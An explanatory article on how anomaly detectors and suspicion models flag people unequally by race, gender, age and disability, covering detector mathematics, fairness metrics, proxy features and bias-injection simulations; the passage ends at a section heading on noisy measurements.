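# Bias in anomaly detection applied to people: how training data and domain differences lead to unequal flagging by race, gender, age and disability

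## How anomaly detectors judge people, and how unequal errors are measured

An *anomaly detector* scores how far each case departs from what it has learned as normal, and flags the cases with the highest scores. Banks use detectors on card payments, companies on logins and network traffic, and medical researchers on images of tissue. But a person can be unusual without being ill or having done anything wrong, and a given detector may rate members of some groups as unusual more often than members of others.

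On 15 September 2017, a full-body scanner at Fort Lauderdale airport in Florida raised an alarm over part of a passenger's body, highlighting the groin on its screen. The passenger, Olivia, is a transgender woman. She told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers patted her down twice, said a man would have to search her, and refused to let her fly when she objected. They cleared her after she lowered her skirt and underwear to show them. Such alarms occur because an officer glances at each passenger before the scan and selects male or female, and the software then checks the body against what it has stored for that sex. Several women who are not transgender also said that their breasts set off the alarm after officers scanned them as male.

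Officers called this kind of result an "anomaly", the word one of them used in 2015 when a scanner at Orlando stopped Shadi Petosky, another transgender woman (Reason, 2015). After the outcry, the agency promised in The Advocate (2015) to drop the term, but the alarms continued under other names. It is hard to say whether the scanner is an anomaly detector in the strict sense, because its manufacturer, L3Harris, keeps the algorithm confidential. Outsiders cannot tell how much of its definition of a normal body came from data and how much an engineer wrote by hand.

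Exam-monitoring software comes closer to the definition. Proctorio (2020), which sells such software to universities, denies in its FAQ that it decides what normal behaviour is. The program flags behaviour for its "stark irregularity compared to the behavior found in other exam attempts", so the norm comes from the other students. Proctorio's guide for instructors describes a "suspicion level", a percentage calculated from suspicious frames and abnormal behaviour, which the software uses to colour and rank students for review. Such a number is an *anomaly score*, and a higher score means a more unusual case. The *threshold* is the score above which the system flags a case. The person affected experiences the *flag* as a search, an interview or an accusation of cheating.

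Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define anomalies formally in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. If normal cases follow a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), the anomalies are all cases x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small cut-off. In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so a detector estimates it or substitutes something easier to compute, such as a distance.

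That definition includes neither harm nor guilt, but an older one shows how those ideas enter. The statistician Hawkins, often quoted in later papers, defined an outlier as an observation that deviates "so much from other observations as to arouse suspicion" that a different mechanism produced it. That inference is reasonable for a faulty sensor but much weaker for people, because healthy or honest people already differ so much from one another. Ruff and colleagues warn that in biomedical data, the variation among normal people is often as large as the difference between normal people and patients, or larger.

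The threshold is usually set for practical reasons. P and Abraham (2020) observe in *Fair Outlier Detection* that the number of flags may simply reflect how much staff time an organisation has set aside for checking them. When that time is fixed, each needless check on one group leaves one fewer for other groups. For this reason, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) treat the overpolicing of a minority and the underpolicing of the majority as one problem in *FAIROD*.

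### Four ways of scoring how unusual someone is

Most experiments on unequal flagging use one or more of four detectors. Local outlier factor and isolation forest apply a fixed definition of an outlier directly to the data. The autoencoder and the deep one-class network train a neural network first.

**Local outlier factor** compares how crowded a person's surroundings are with how crowded the neighbours' surroundings are. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, introduced it in 2000. The analyst chooses a number k and a way of measuring the distance d between two cases. The calculation then has three steps:

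reach(p, o) = the larger of d(p, o) and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of p)

LOF(p) = (average density of p's neighbours) / density(p)

The first line only stops very small distances from producing enormous densities. The last line divides the neighbours' average density by the person's. If a person's average reach is 4 and the neighbours' average reach is 1, the densities are 0.25 and 1, and the score is 4. If the neighbours' average reach is also 4, the score is 1. Breunig and colleagues proved that cases deep inside a reasonably even cluster always score close to 1, however sparse the cluster.

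"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" gives an example with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. A rule that uses one distance for the whole data set cannot flag the stray point without also flagging many points in the loose cluster, which are no closer to each other than the stray point is to its neighbours. A local rule, which compares each point with those around it, can flag the stray point without flagging them. If the loose cluster represents a group of people whose lives vary more than the majority's, the choice between a local and a global rule already looks like a choice about fairness.

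**Isolation forest** skips distances and counts cuts. The algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a random value between the lowest and highest in the data, splits the cases there, and repeats on each part until every case stands alone or the process hits a depth limit. It builds many such trees and averages the number of cuts each case needed. Teaching slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an illustration by Liu, Ting and Zhou, who published the method in 2008: 12 random cuts to isolate a point in the crowd, 4 to isolate an anomaly. The score is

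s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts for case x and c(n) is a typical number for a sample of n cases. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), a paper on the running of a particle accelerator, writes the correction out as c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n, with H(m) roughly ln(m) + 0.577. For a sample of 256 cases, c(n) is about 10.2, so 4 cuts give a score of 0.76 and 12 cuts give 0.44. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) gives the usual reading: close to 1 is anomalous, around 0.5 or below is normal. The formula is the same for accelerators, beehives and benefit claimants.

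It is easiest to see why random cuts isolate some cases so quickly when there is only one feature. *RIFT* (2026), which derives the exact solution for a single feature, starts from the fact that a random cut lands in a given gap with probability equal to the gap's width divided by the whole range. Take a group of people whose ages run from 20 to 30, plus one person of 70. The ages span 50 years, and the gap between 30 and 70 covers 40 of them. The first cut on age therefore has a four in five chance of separating the 70-year-old from everyone else.

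An **autoencoder** is a neural network in two halves. The encoder E squeezes a case, say a photograph, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D rebuilds the case from that list. Training adjusts the network so that the average difference between original and copy, over all the training cases, is as small as possible. Common patterns get through the bottleneck well and rare ones come out distorted. The distortion is the *reconstruction error*, which serves as the anomaly score:

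s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Designers have little to guide their choice of how tight to make the bottleneck when they have no labelled anomalies. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. A network that doesn't compress its input copies everything, so nothing stands out. If the network compresses the input to a single value, the best copy it can make is the mean, so the score is effectively the distance from the average person.

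The same paper introduced the **deep one-class network**, or Deep SVDD. It drops the decoder. A network φ turns each case into a point, training pulls those points as close as possible to a centre c, and the score of a new case is its squared distance from that centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The designers fix the centre, c, before training, although accounts of the method sometimes call it learned. They usually set it to the mean of the untrained network's outputs on a sample of the data, so it depends on who is in that sample. If training could also move the centre, the network could reach a perfect result by sending every input to the same point, and it would then detect nothing. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, add that a single centre can represent only one kind of normal, whereas an autoencoder with several units in its bottleneck can represent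 several.

*Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2025) surveys newer detectors built on large pre-trained models. Some of these receive only an image and a written question asking whether it contains an anomaly. What counts as normal then depends largely on the model's general training data and the wording of the question, and may not depend at all on the population being inspected. Scores from the four older detectors can at least be traced to their training cases.

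### Detectors without labels and models with them

All four are *unsupervised detectors*, which train on unlabelled data or only on cases assumed to be normal. In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues explain that this approach dominates because labelled anomalies are often unavailable, and the few that exist seldom cover every way a case can be anomalous.

Welfare offices, tax authorities and police forces often have labels from old investigations. They can train a *supervised suspicion model* on these past cases, each labelled as wrongdoing or not, and use it to choose whom to investigate. Amsterdam built one to screen welfare applicants. Such a model measures how closely someone resembles people whom investigators caught before, not how unusual that person is. A claimant with an odd but harmless history may therefore get a high anomaly score and a low suspicion score, and a claimant with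 a very ordinary history may get the reverse.

This section covers unsupervised anomaly detectors and supervised models together because both produce a score to which an organisation applies a threshold, and a person who receives a letter cannot tell which kind of system flagged them. Breunig and colleagues already expected that outlier detection might lead to the construction of fraud models, and Shekhar and colleagues describe how this happens. Inspectors audit the people whom an unsupervised detector flagged, and the audit results become labels for training a supervised model. If the detector flagged one group too often, that group is overrepresented in the new training set.

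Supervised models and unsupervised detectors can become biased in different ways. A supervised model learns from past labels, which can be "tainted", meaning that they record what investigators believed or where they looked as well as what people did. Suppose inspectors visited immigrant households twice as often as others and cheating was equally common in both groups. The files would then hold twice as many proven cases per immigrant household, and a model that counted every household without a proven case as innocent would learn that immigrant households are riskier. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) point out in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* that an unsupervised detector cannot have this problem because it never trains on labels.

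Training a detector without labels keeps prejudiced labels out of its training, but the same prejudice can enter through the features. Ding and colleagues mention arrest counts, which racial disparities in arrests can inflate for African Americans. A detector that uses arrest counts as an input will take in that disparity. Labels can also influence the detector if an organisation tunes it by checking which settings best reproduce old investigations.

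Unsupervised detectors have their own weakness. They train without labels, so they have no direct way to tell features that bear on wrongdoing from features that merely vary. An unusual surname spelling and an unusual bank transfer may both raise the score. Ding and colleagues sort features into those that indicate the conduct sought, those that only reveal group membership, and those that do neither. They call a detector fair if its flags depend only on the first kind.

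Deleting the sensitive column does not solve this for either kind of system, because proxies for it can remain in the data. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. A *proxy* is a feature that indirectly reveals a protected attribute. Shekhar and colleagues give the postal code as an example, and P and Abraham add income and choice of profession.

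### Counting errors group by group

Anyone who says a system treats groups unequally has to specify what is unequal. The usual measures are all calculated from a few counts. In the invented example below, a detector has screened 10,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B for fraud, and we know which of them committed it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000 | 1,000 |
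| True cases | 500 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 300 | 60 |
| Normal members | 9,500 | 900 |
| Normal members flagged | 300 | 60 |
| All flagged | 600 | 120 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that truly has the condition or conduct the detector is meant to find, which is 5% in A and 10% in B. The *flag rate* is the share of a group that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, which is 6% in A (600 of 10,000) and 12% in B. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of a group's true cases that the detector flags, which is 60% in both groups. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people in a group who are not true cases but are flagged anyway, which is 3.2% in A (300 of 9,500) and 6.7% in B (60 of 900). *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are true cases, which is 50% in both groups.

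Researchers often report these as ratios between groups. Livanos and Davidson divide the larger flag rate by the smaller, which gives a ratio of 2 for the table. This ratio shows the size of the gap but not which group is flagged more often. When base rates differ, Ding and colleagues suggest dividing the ratio of flag rates by the ratio of base rates. For the table, the result is 1, which means the detector has not amplified the existing difference in base rates.

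*Statistical parity* means equal flag rates across groups, and the detector in the table fails it. Researchers disagree about whether it should pass. P and Abraham defend parity, arguing that because nobody chooses their ethnicity or sex, the inconvenience of a flag should fall on groups in proportion to their size, even if someone believes the groups offend at different rates. Ding and colleagues hold that unequal flagging can be appropriate where there is evidence that base rates differ. Shekhar and colleagues want parity but warn that it is not much use alone. Flagging 6% of everyone at random satisfies it, and so does a detector that finds the real fraudsters in group A but flags the same share of group B at random, which is worse for group B than flagging everyone at random.

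Parity does have one large practical advantage, because it can be computed without knowing who is guilty. In real deployments, investigators usually learn the truth only about the people they examine. That is enough to calculate precision, if the investigations are sound, but not the true positive rate, which also depends on the true cases the system missed. The false positive rate can be approximated if the conduct is rare. Nearly everyone in a group is then normal, so dividing the number of people wrongly flagged by the size of the whole group gives a close estimate. In the table, this gives 3.0% and 6.0%, against true values of 3.2% and 6.7%. An organisation that records group membership and the outcomes of its investigations can therefore estimate which groups bear the false alarms, even if it doesn't know how much fraud it is missing.

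### When base rates differ

An advocate for group B could say that its honest members are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as honest members of the other group. The agency could answer that flags are equally reliable in both groups, since half of the flags in each are correct. Both statements are accurate calculations from the same table.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate. The flagged true cases make up a share TPR × p of the group. If precision is the fraction of flags that are right, then each right flag comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying gives the wrongly flagged as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group that is normal, gives the false positive rate:

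FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR

With a precision of 0.5, the middle term, (1 − precision)/precision, is 1. If the TPR is 0.6, a group with a base rate of 5% has a false positive rate of 0.053 × 0.6, or about 3.2%, and a group with a base rate of 10% has one of 0.111 × 0.6, or about 6.7%. When groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in the trivial cases where the detector never flags a normal person or never catches a true case.

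Making one measure equal across the two groups makes another unequal. If the agency lowers B's false positive rate to A's 3.2% and still catches 60 of B's 100 true cases, it wrongly flags about 28 people in B. Precision in B then rises to 68% while A's stays at 50%, so a flag is weaker evidence against a member of A than against a member of B. If the agency instead requires statistical parity, it flags 6% of B, or 60 people, and can still catch 60 true cases only if every flag is correct. At the old precision of 50%, it would catch 30, and the true positive rate in B would fall to half of A's.

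Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this relation to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a risk score rather than an anomaly detector, but the arithmetic applies to any system that uses a threshold. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that precision was equal across the two groups. Using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found both claims correct. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, and assuming equal precision and equal true positive rates, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their true positive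 rate was actually higher than that of white defendants, which widens the gap further.

The base rate p is an input to the formula, and for people it is often the least reliable number in the calculation because it depends on who was watched. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded rate rises, and a score can show equal precision against the records while actually being less precise for that group. A gap in false positive rates can therefore have at least two explanations, a real difference in conduct or a difference in how closely each group was watched, and the formula cannot be used to tell them apart. It also doesn't justify every gap, because the conflict arises only where base rates differ. A detector can easily flag the normal members of one group more often even when the base rates are identical.

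## Theory: why rare, varied or badly measured groups get higher anomaly scores

To see how unequal flagging arises when base rates are equal, suppose a detector uses the exact population density, with no estimation error or tainted records. Suppose also that the population contains no true cases, so every flag is a false alarm.

### The effect of group size

Group A makes up 90% of the population and group B makes up 10%. The density of the whole population at a point x is the sum of the two group densities, each multiplied by the group's share:

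p(x) = 0.9 × p_A(x) + 0.1 × p_B(x)

The anomaly score is s(x) = −ln p(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged and turns ratios of density into differences in score.

Suppose the two groups have the same shape but lie far apart on the features. Near a member of A, p_B is practically zero, so the score is −ln 0.9 − ln p_A(x). Near a member of B, it is −ln 0.1 − ln p_B(x). Any member of B can be compared with someone at the same position in A, such as the centre. Their within-group densities are equal and cancel, so the member of B scores higher by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.2.

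How many flags that produces depends on the shape of the groups. Let there be one feature, and let each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. For someone z standard deviations from their own group's centre, the within-group part of the score is z²/2 plus a constant. A single threshold on the score therefore falls at different distances in the two groups:

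z_B² = z_A² − 2 ln 9 = z_A² − 4.39

If the threshold flags 1.2% of A, then z_A is 2.512, and its square is 6.31. Subtracting 4.39 leaves 1.92, so z_B is 1.38. About 17% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.38 standard deviations from the centre. In a population of 10,000, the detector flags 108 of the 9,000 people in A and 166 of the 1,000 in B, so B receives about 61% of the flags.

| Cut-off in A | Members of A flagged | Cut-off in B | Members of B flagged |
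|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.27% | 2.15 | 3.2% |
| 2.51 | 1.2% | 1.38 | 17% |
| 2.10 | 3.6% | 0 | 100% |

At the threshold in the last row, the centre of B is only as dense as the fringe of A, so the most typical member of B looks as unusual as someone in the outermost 3.6% of A.

Collecting more data would not change these numbers, because the detector already has the exact density. B scores higher because it is a tenth of the actual population. Shekhar and colleagues saw the same tendency in a simulation with two features. They started with groups of equal size and shrank one of them, and its scores and relative flag rate rose.

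In this derivation, group size affects the anomaly score only if the features are distributed differently in the two groups. If the distributions were identical, p_A and p_B would be the same function, and their weighted sum would equal that function whatever the groups' shares were.

### The effect of spread and of bad measurement

A group can also draw extra flags because its normal members differ more from one another. Suppose a simpler detector flags anyone more than 1.96 of group A's standard deviations from a centre that groups A and B share. It flags 5% of A. If B's standard deviation is 1.5 times as large, the cut-off is only 1.96/1.5 = 1.31 of B's standard deviations from the centre, so the detector flags about 19% of B.

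A stricter threshold reduces false alarms in both groups but increases the ratio between their rates. At 3 standard deviations, the detector flags 0.27% of A and 4.6% of B, so the ratio rises from about 4 to 17.

A detector that learns each group's shape does better but doesn't remove the gap. Spreading the same people over 1.5 times the width divides their density by 1.5, which adds ln 1.5, or 0.41, to every score. If two groups are equally large and far apart, a threshold that flags 5% of the narrow group flags about 8% of the wide one. The effects of small size and wide spread add up. If B is a tenth of the population and 1.5 times as spread out as A, its scores rise by ln 13.5, and a threshold that flags 1.2% of A flags about 29% of B.

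Greater spread may be real, or it may come from measurement error. Ding and colleagues list sources of such error, including survey questions, cameras and laboratory tests not tuned for a disadvantaged group, and self-reported answers that are less accurate in some groups. Random error adds to the variance. If the true values have a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 1.25, the recorded values have a variance of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Random error only slightly larger than the true variation between people is therefore enough to produce the 19% flagging rate. Systematic error shifts the group's values instead of spreading them out. If the instrument reads one standard deviation too high for everyone in B, the 1.96 cut-off flags about 17% of them.

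Ding and colleagues conclude from this, and I think they are right in substance, that the detector calculates scores the same way whether a group's wide spread or sparseness comes from bad data or reflects a fact about the people in it.

 Cleaning the records helps only in the first case.

### How compression produces the same gap

Autoencoders do not compute a density, but limited capacity leads to a similar result. Training minimises the total reconstruction error, which Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, write as the sum of two group totals:

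total error = Σ over A of ‖x − D(E(x))‖² + Σ over B of ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

If group A has 9,000 people and group B has 1,000, cutting A's average error by 1 lowers the total error as much as cutting B's by 9. A model trained to minimize total error will therefore fit A when it cannot fit both groups well.

Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, picks a fixed number of directions in the data, describes each case by its position along them, and rebuilds the case from that description. It picks the directions that minimise the average squared error. Suppose that A makes up 90% of the data and B 10%, that members of A differ only on feature 1 and members of B only on feature 2, each with a variance of 1, and that PCA may keep one direction. The average squared error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it keeps feature 1, and 0.9 if it keeps feature 2. PCA therefore keeps feature 1, which rebuilds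 everyone in A perfectly but loses everything that distinguishes the members of B from one another. It would keep feature 2 only if B's variance exceeded 9.

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues measured this in *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), using 42-by-42-pixel images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs. PCA rebuilt women's faces less accurately than men's. With 20 directions, the gap was up to 10% of the total reconstruction error. The gap remained when the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely to appear.

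That can happen in the two-feature example. If the groups are the same size but A has a variance of 1.1 and B has a variance of 1, PCA still keeps A's direction, so A's error remains zero and B's remains 1. Equal sampling gives the groups equal weight in the total, but one group can still be harder to compress than the other.

Samadi and colleagues proposed a fair version of PCA, which measures how far each group's error exceeds the lowest error the group could have had with its own directions. With two groups, the method minimises the larger excess, and the two are equal at the optimum. On the face data, this lowered the excess for women and raised it for men. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, add the worst group's excess to the usual objective as a penalty. They prove that, in the typical case, a small penalty reduces that excess in proportion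 to the penalty's size, while the total error grows only with the square of that size, so the first reductions add very little total error. They also show, under a technical condition, that the solution is ordinary PCA with different group weights, which the data determine. Equal weights are only one choice, and there is no general reason why they should be the fair one.

Fair PCA equalises excess error across groups, which is the wrong quantity for anomaly detection because the anomaly score is the raw error. If one group is hard to compress under any choice of directions, its excess error can be zero while its scores stay high, and a common threshold will still flag it more often.

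These results carry over to the simplest autoencoders. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, recall that a fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the same directions as PCA. Non-linear networks are less predictable. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine neural networks that compress face images. At low bitrates, the networks lightened the skin in African faces, while other groups' skin type changed much less. Yet standard measures of pixel error were nearly identical across racial groups, so a detector that scored these faces by pixel error would have shown almost no racial gap, even though compression erased more of what was distinctive about African faces.

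Giving a model more capacity can lower the scores of rare or varied groups, but it can also stop the model from detecting anomalies. In the two-feature example, a model that keeps both directions rebuilds everyone in B perfectly, but it also rebuilds every other combination of the two features, including cases that resemble neither group, so it detects nothing. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) argues more generally that, among models that rebuild all normal cases exactly, those that can output only normal cases keep anomalies as far as possible from their outputs. A linear model cannot do this when normal people fall into several groups with different directions, because it must also cover the combinations between them. Bouman and Heskes prove that such a model can give a zero score to cases arbitrarily far from all the training data.

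### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

The calculations above used only x, not group membership, and B's scores rose because x separated the groups. Deleting a column for race or sex therefore does little while strong proxies remain. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this "redundant encoding" and gives the example of months or years of online activity, which may reveal group membership even if nobody has identified which details reveal it.

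How strongly a feature reveals membership follows from Bayes' rule, which Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses to test for proxies:

odds of membership given the feature = evidence from the feature × odds of membership beforehand

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common a value is inside the group than outside it. If a group makes up 10% of the population, the odds that a person belongs to it are 1 to 9 before any features are considered. A value four times as common in the group raises the probability of membership from 10% to 31%. Three independent features with such values multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 88%. Checking features one at a time can miss their combined effect, so Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all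 the other features together and use its accuracy to measure proxy strength.

Rare groups are also harder to protect with a fixed rule. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, considers a rule that treats a feature as a proxy for a group if any value of the feature implies at least a 95% probability of belonging to that group. To reach that threshold, a value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside if the group is half the population, but about 614 times as common if the group is 3%. The rule would therefore miss strong proxies for small groups.

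A feature can also be a proxy for group membership when both groups have the same average. In the earlier example of unequal spread, the equal means leave the feature uncorrelated with membership, but a value 3 standard deviations from the centre is about eight times as common in the wider group. Sharma's test therefore searches for the range of a feature that reveals most about membership. An anomaly detector flags people with extreme values like these.

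Removing every proxy is rarely practical, because some also help detect the conduct being sought. Sharma gives the example of credit history length, which predicts repayment but also reveals age. Capping long histories at a maximum value keeps some of the signal and hides the oldest applicants among the others.

Supervised suspicion models depend on proxies differently. Ceccon and colleagues removed varying shares of a disadvantaged group, in some runs the whole group, from the training data of ordinary classifiers and tested them on unaltered data. Under-representation did less harm than they had expected from the literature, and proxies combined with biased labels did much more. This is consistent with the derivation for group size, because a classifier can apply a rule learned from a large group to a small one, whereas a density-based detector's score depends directly on the group's share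 of the data.

### Separate thresholds for each group

If B's scores are 2.2 too high, an agency could set B's threshold 2.2 higher. This works in the first example because the groups' score distributions have the same shape and the ranking within each group is sound, so both flag rates become 1.2%.

The agency must then know each person's group when it decides whom to flag. Many organisations do not record race or disability. Shekhar and colleagues also note that using a protected attribute at that stage is unlawful in many settings, such as employment. Samadi and colleagues point out that training a separate model for each group raises similar legal and ethical concerns.

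Changing the threshold also cannot fix a poor ranking. In the earlier example, recorded values in the badly measured group, B, have a standard deviation of 1.5. If true cases in both groups lie on average 3 units from the centre, with the same spread as normal members of their group, the cut-off of 1.96 in A flags 5% of normal members and catches 85% of true cases. To flag only 5% of normal members in B, the agency must raise B's cut-off to 2.94, which equalises the false positive rates but catches only 52% of B's true cases. Better measurement would let the detector flag fewer normal members of B and catch more true cases at the same time, which no change of threshold can do.

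Groups also contain smaller groups. If 10% of B differ from the rest of B in the same way that B differs from A, the first derivation also applies within B, and most of the people flagged by a threshold set for B as a whole will come from that 10%.

### What the theory cannot settle

The figures of 17% and 19% depend on the chosen assumptions, and modest changes to those assumptions change them a lot. With ten independent features instead of one, and everything else in the first example unchanged, a threshold that flags 1.2% of A flags about 5% of B. The difference in score is still 2.2, but scores now vary more within each group, so that difference pushes fewer people over the threshold. Real groups overlap, their features are correlated, and few of those features follow a bell curve.

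The choice of detector also matters. Ding and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, local outlier factor and isolation forest react to a sparser group in opposite directions.

The way an agency records a feature can also change the gap in scores between groups. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that rewriting the data in a different but equivalent form can produce any ranking of densities. Stretching a scale lowers the density along it. Stretching it ninefold over the range where group A lies would lower A's density to B's level and remove the gap of 2.2, even though the data would hold the same information. Switching from income to the logarithm of income is a milder change of this kind. Le Lan and Dinh observe that researchers rarely justify their choice of representation, so the size of the gap in a given system has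 to be measured.

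## Simulations that inject a known bias into clean data

In a real data set, nobody knows for certain which biases are present, so it is hard to trace a gap in flag rates to its cause. Ding and colleagues therefore simulated an unbiased population, introduced one known bias at a time into the data, and measured which group each detector then flagged more.

### The simulated population

The population has two groups of 1,000 people with equal base rates of either 5% or 10%. The runs detailed in the appendix use 10%, so each group contains 100 true cases. Each person has 15 features. Five are proxies, which average 5 in group A and 20 in group B and are unrelated to wrongdoing. Five are incriminating features, which average 0 for normal people in both groups and differ for true cases. The last five are unrelated to either group or wrongdoing. The detectors receive no group label.

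The true cases are either clustered or scattered. Clustered cases average 3 instead of 0 on the incriminating features, like a ring of fraudsters who all use the same trick. Scattered cases have 3 to 15 times the normal variance on a random selection of those features, so each one is unusual in a different way.

Ding and colleagues then altered group B and left A alone.

| Injected bias | Change to group B | Strongest setting |
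|---|---|---|
| Fewer samples | Members removed at random | 80% removed, 24 true cases left |
| Missing true cases | Only true cases removed | 80% removed, 20 true cases left |
| Noisy measurement | More variance on proxies and incriminating features | Variance multiplied by up to 6 |
| Disguised membership | Some members take A's values on a random subset of proxies | 40% of members |

The detectors tested were local outlier factor, isolation forest, an autoencoder, and FairOD, an autoencoder whose training also penalises unequal treatment of the groups. The results are averages over ten simulated populations for local outlier factor and isolation forest, and over five for the two autoencoders.

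The simulated task is easier than a real one in several ways. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so the groups lie 15 standard deviations apart on every proxy, while real groups overlap. The researchers also used the true labels to tune every detector except isolation forest, which kept its default settings. An agency without labels could not do this. With clustered cases and unequal group sizes, for instance, the best k for local outlier factor was 240 when the data held 200 true cases and 196 when they held 156. Finally, the detectors scored the same people they were trained on, which rules out domain shift, a difference between the people a detector was trained on and the people it scores.

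Each detector's threshold is set so that it flags exactly as many people as there are true cases, which means that every flag on a normal person leaves one true case missed. A sharp rise in false alarms in group B can therefore lower the true positive rate in group A.

### Which group each detector harmed

The table shows which group had more false alarms or less reliable flags. Ding and colleagues plot the group rates as curves without listing the values, so the direction of each difference between groups is clearer than its size.

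| Bias injected into B | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer samples | A | B | B | Neither |
| Missing true cases | B | B | B | B |
| Noise, clustered cases | Little difference | B, slightly | Little difference | Little difference |
| Noise, scattered cases | B | B | B | B |
| Disguised membership | B, strongly | B, slightly | B | B |

### Thinning out one group

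When Ding and colleagues removed members of B at random, isolation forest flagged a much larger share of those who remained. It still caught most true cases in B but flagged many more normal members, and its overall accuracy fell steeply. Because a smaller group contributes less to the total error that training minimises, the autoencoder also flagged too many members of B, though less severely.

The paper's second proposition explains the result for isolation forest. Random cuts are more likely to fall in wide gaps. Members of a thinned group are further apart, so cuts separate them sooner and their anomaly scores rise. The gap between normal people and true cases is equally wide in both groups, so cuts are equally likely to fall there, and the forest still detects some of A's true cases.

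Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula for a single feature that puts numbers on this. For the highest of n points, the average number of cuts needed is

h(xₙ) = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁) / (xₙ − xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 2 to n

Suppose seven members of group A stand at the whole numbers from 0 to 6, and seven members of group B stand at those from 20 to 26. By symmetry, the people at 0 and 26 each need 3.4 cuts on average to be isolated. If the people at 21, 23 and 25 drop out of the data, the person at 26 needs only 2.8 cuts and so becomes more anomalous, while the person at 0 still needs 3.4.

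The theory is less secure with more features. Zheng and colleagues show that the simple rules behind their formula fail for four points and two features. Ding and colleagues argue that the gap between the groups widens as features are added, but they treat the denominator in their proof as roughly constant when it is the product of the features' ranges. If each feature has a range of 10, and neighbours are 2 apart on each feature in group B and 1 apart in group A, the expression in the proof gives a difference of 0.1 with one feature and 0.03 with two, although the ratio between the groups grows from 2 to 4.

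Local outlier factor did the opposite and flagged B less, which left A with more false alarms and lower precision. The first proposition concerns clustered true cases in two groups of equal size, one sparser than the other. Its expression for the expected score of a true case can be rearranged as

LOF = m/k + (1 − m/k) × Δ/d

Here m is the number of true cases in the cluster, k is the number of neighbours compared, Δ is the distance from the true cases to the normal members, and d is the typical distance between members of the same cluster. The expression requires k to be larger than m. Otherwise, all of a true case's neighbours are also true cases, so its score is about 1 and the cluster goes undetected, an effect called masking.

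With 100 true cases, k = 240 and Δ = 3d, a true case scores 2.2. In a sparser group where Δ = 1.5d, it scores 1.3, and if Δ equals d, it scores 1, the same as a normal member. The true cases in B become hard to tell from their neighbours, so A receives more of the flags. People in B may welcome being missed when a flag leads to an investigation, but not when it leads to the diagnosis of a disease.

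But the proposition doesn't fully explain the experiment. Thinning also cut the number of true cases in B from 100 to 24, and in the formula a smaller m raises the score. Something must have outweighed this, possibly k, which was 154 at the strongest setting, when only about 200 people remained in B. Each person's "local" neighbourhood then covered about three quarters of the group, which would flatten the differences within it.

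Under this bias, FairOD's flag rates and true positive rates stayed close to equal across groups, and the gaps in false positive rate and precision stayed small.

### Removing only the true cases

The second experiment removed up to 80% of B's true cases but none of its normal members. Overall accuracy barely changed, but precision in B fell below precision in A for all four detectors, because each flagged members of B at a rate above B's new base rate. With clustered cases, local outlier factor also caught fewer of A's true cases, because A's cluster was now the larger one and its members masked one another more.

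Some of the fall in precision comes from B's lower base rate. At the strongest setting, B has 20 true cases among 920 people, a base rate of 2.2% against 10% in A. A detector that caught 80% of true cases and wrongly flagged 2% of normal members in both groups would have a precision of 82% in A (80 of 98 flags) and 47% in B (16 of 34). Lower precision in B is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the detector than the results for thinned groups, where the base rates stayed about equal.

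### Noisy and shifted measurements

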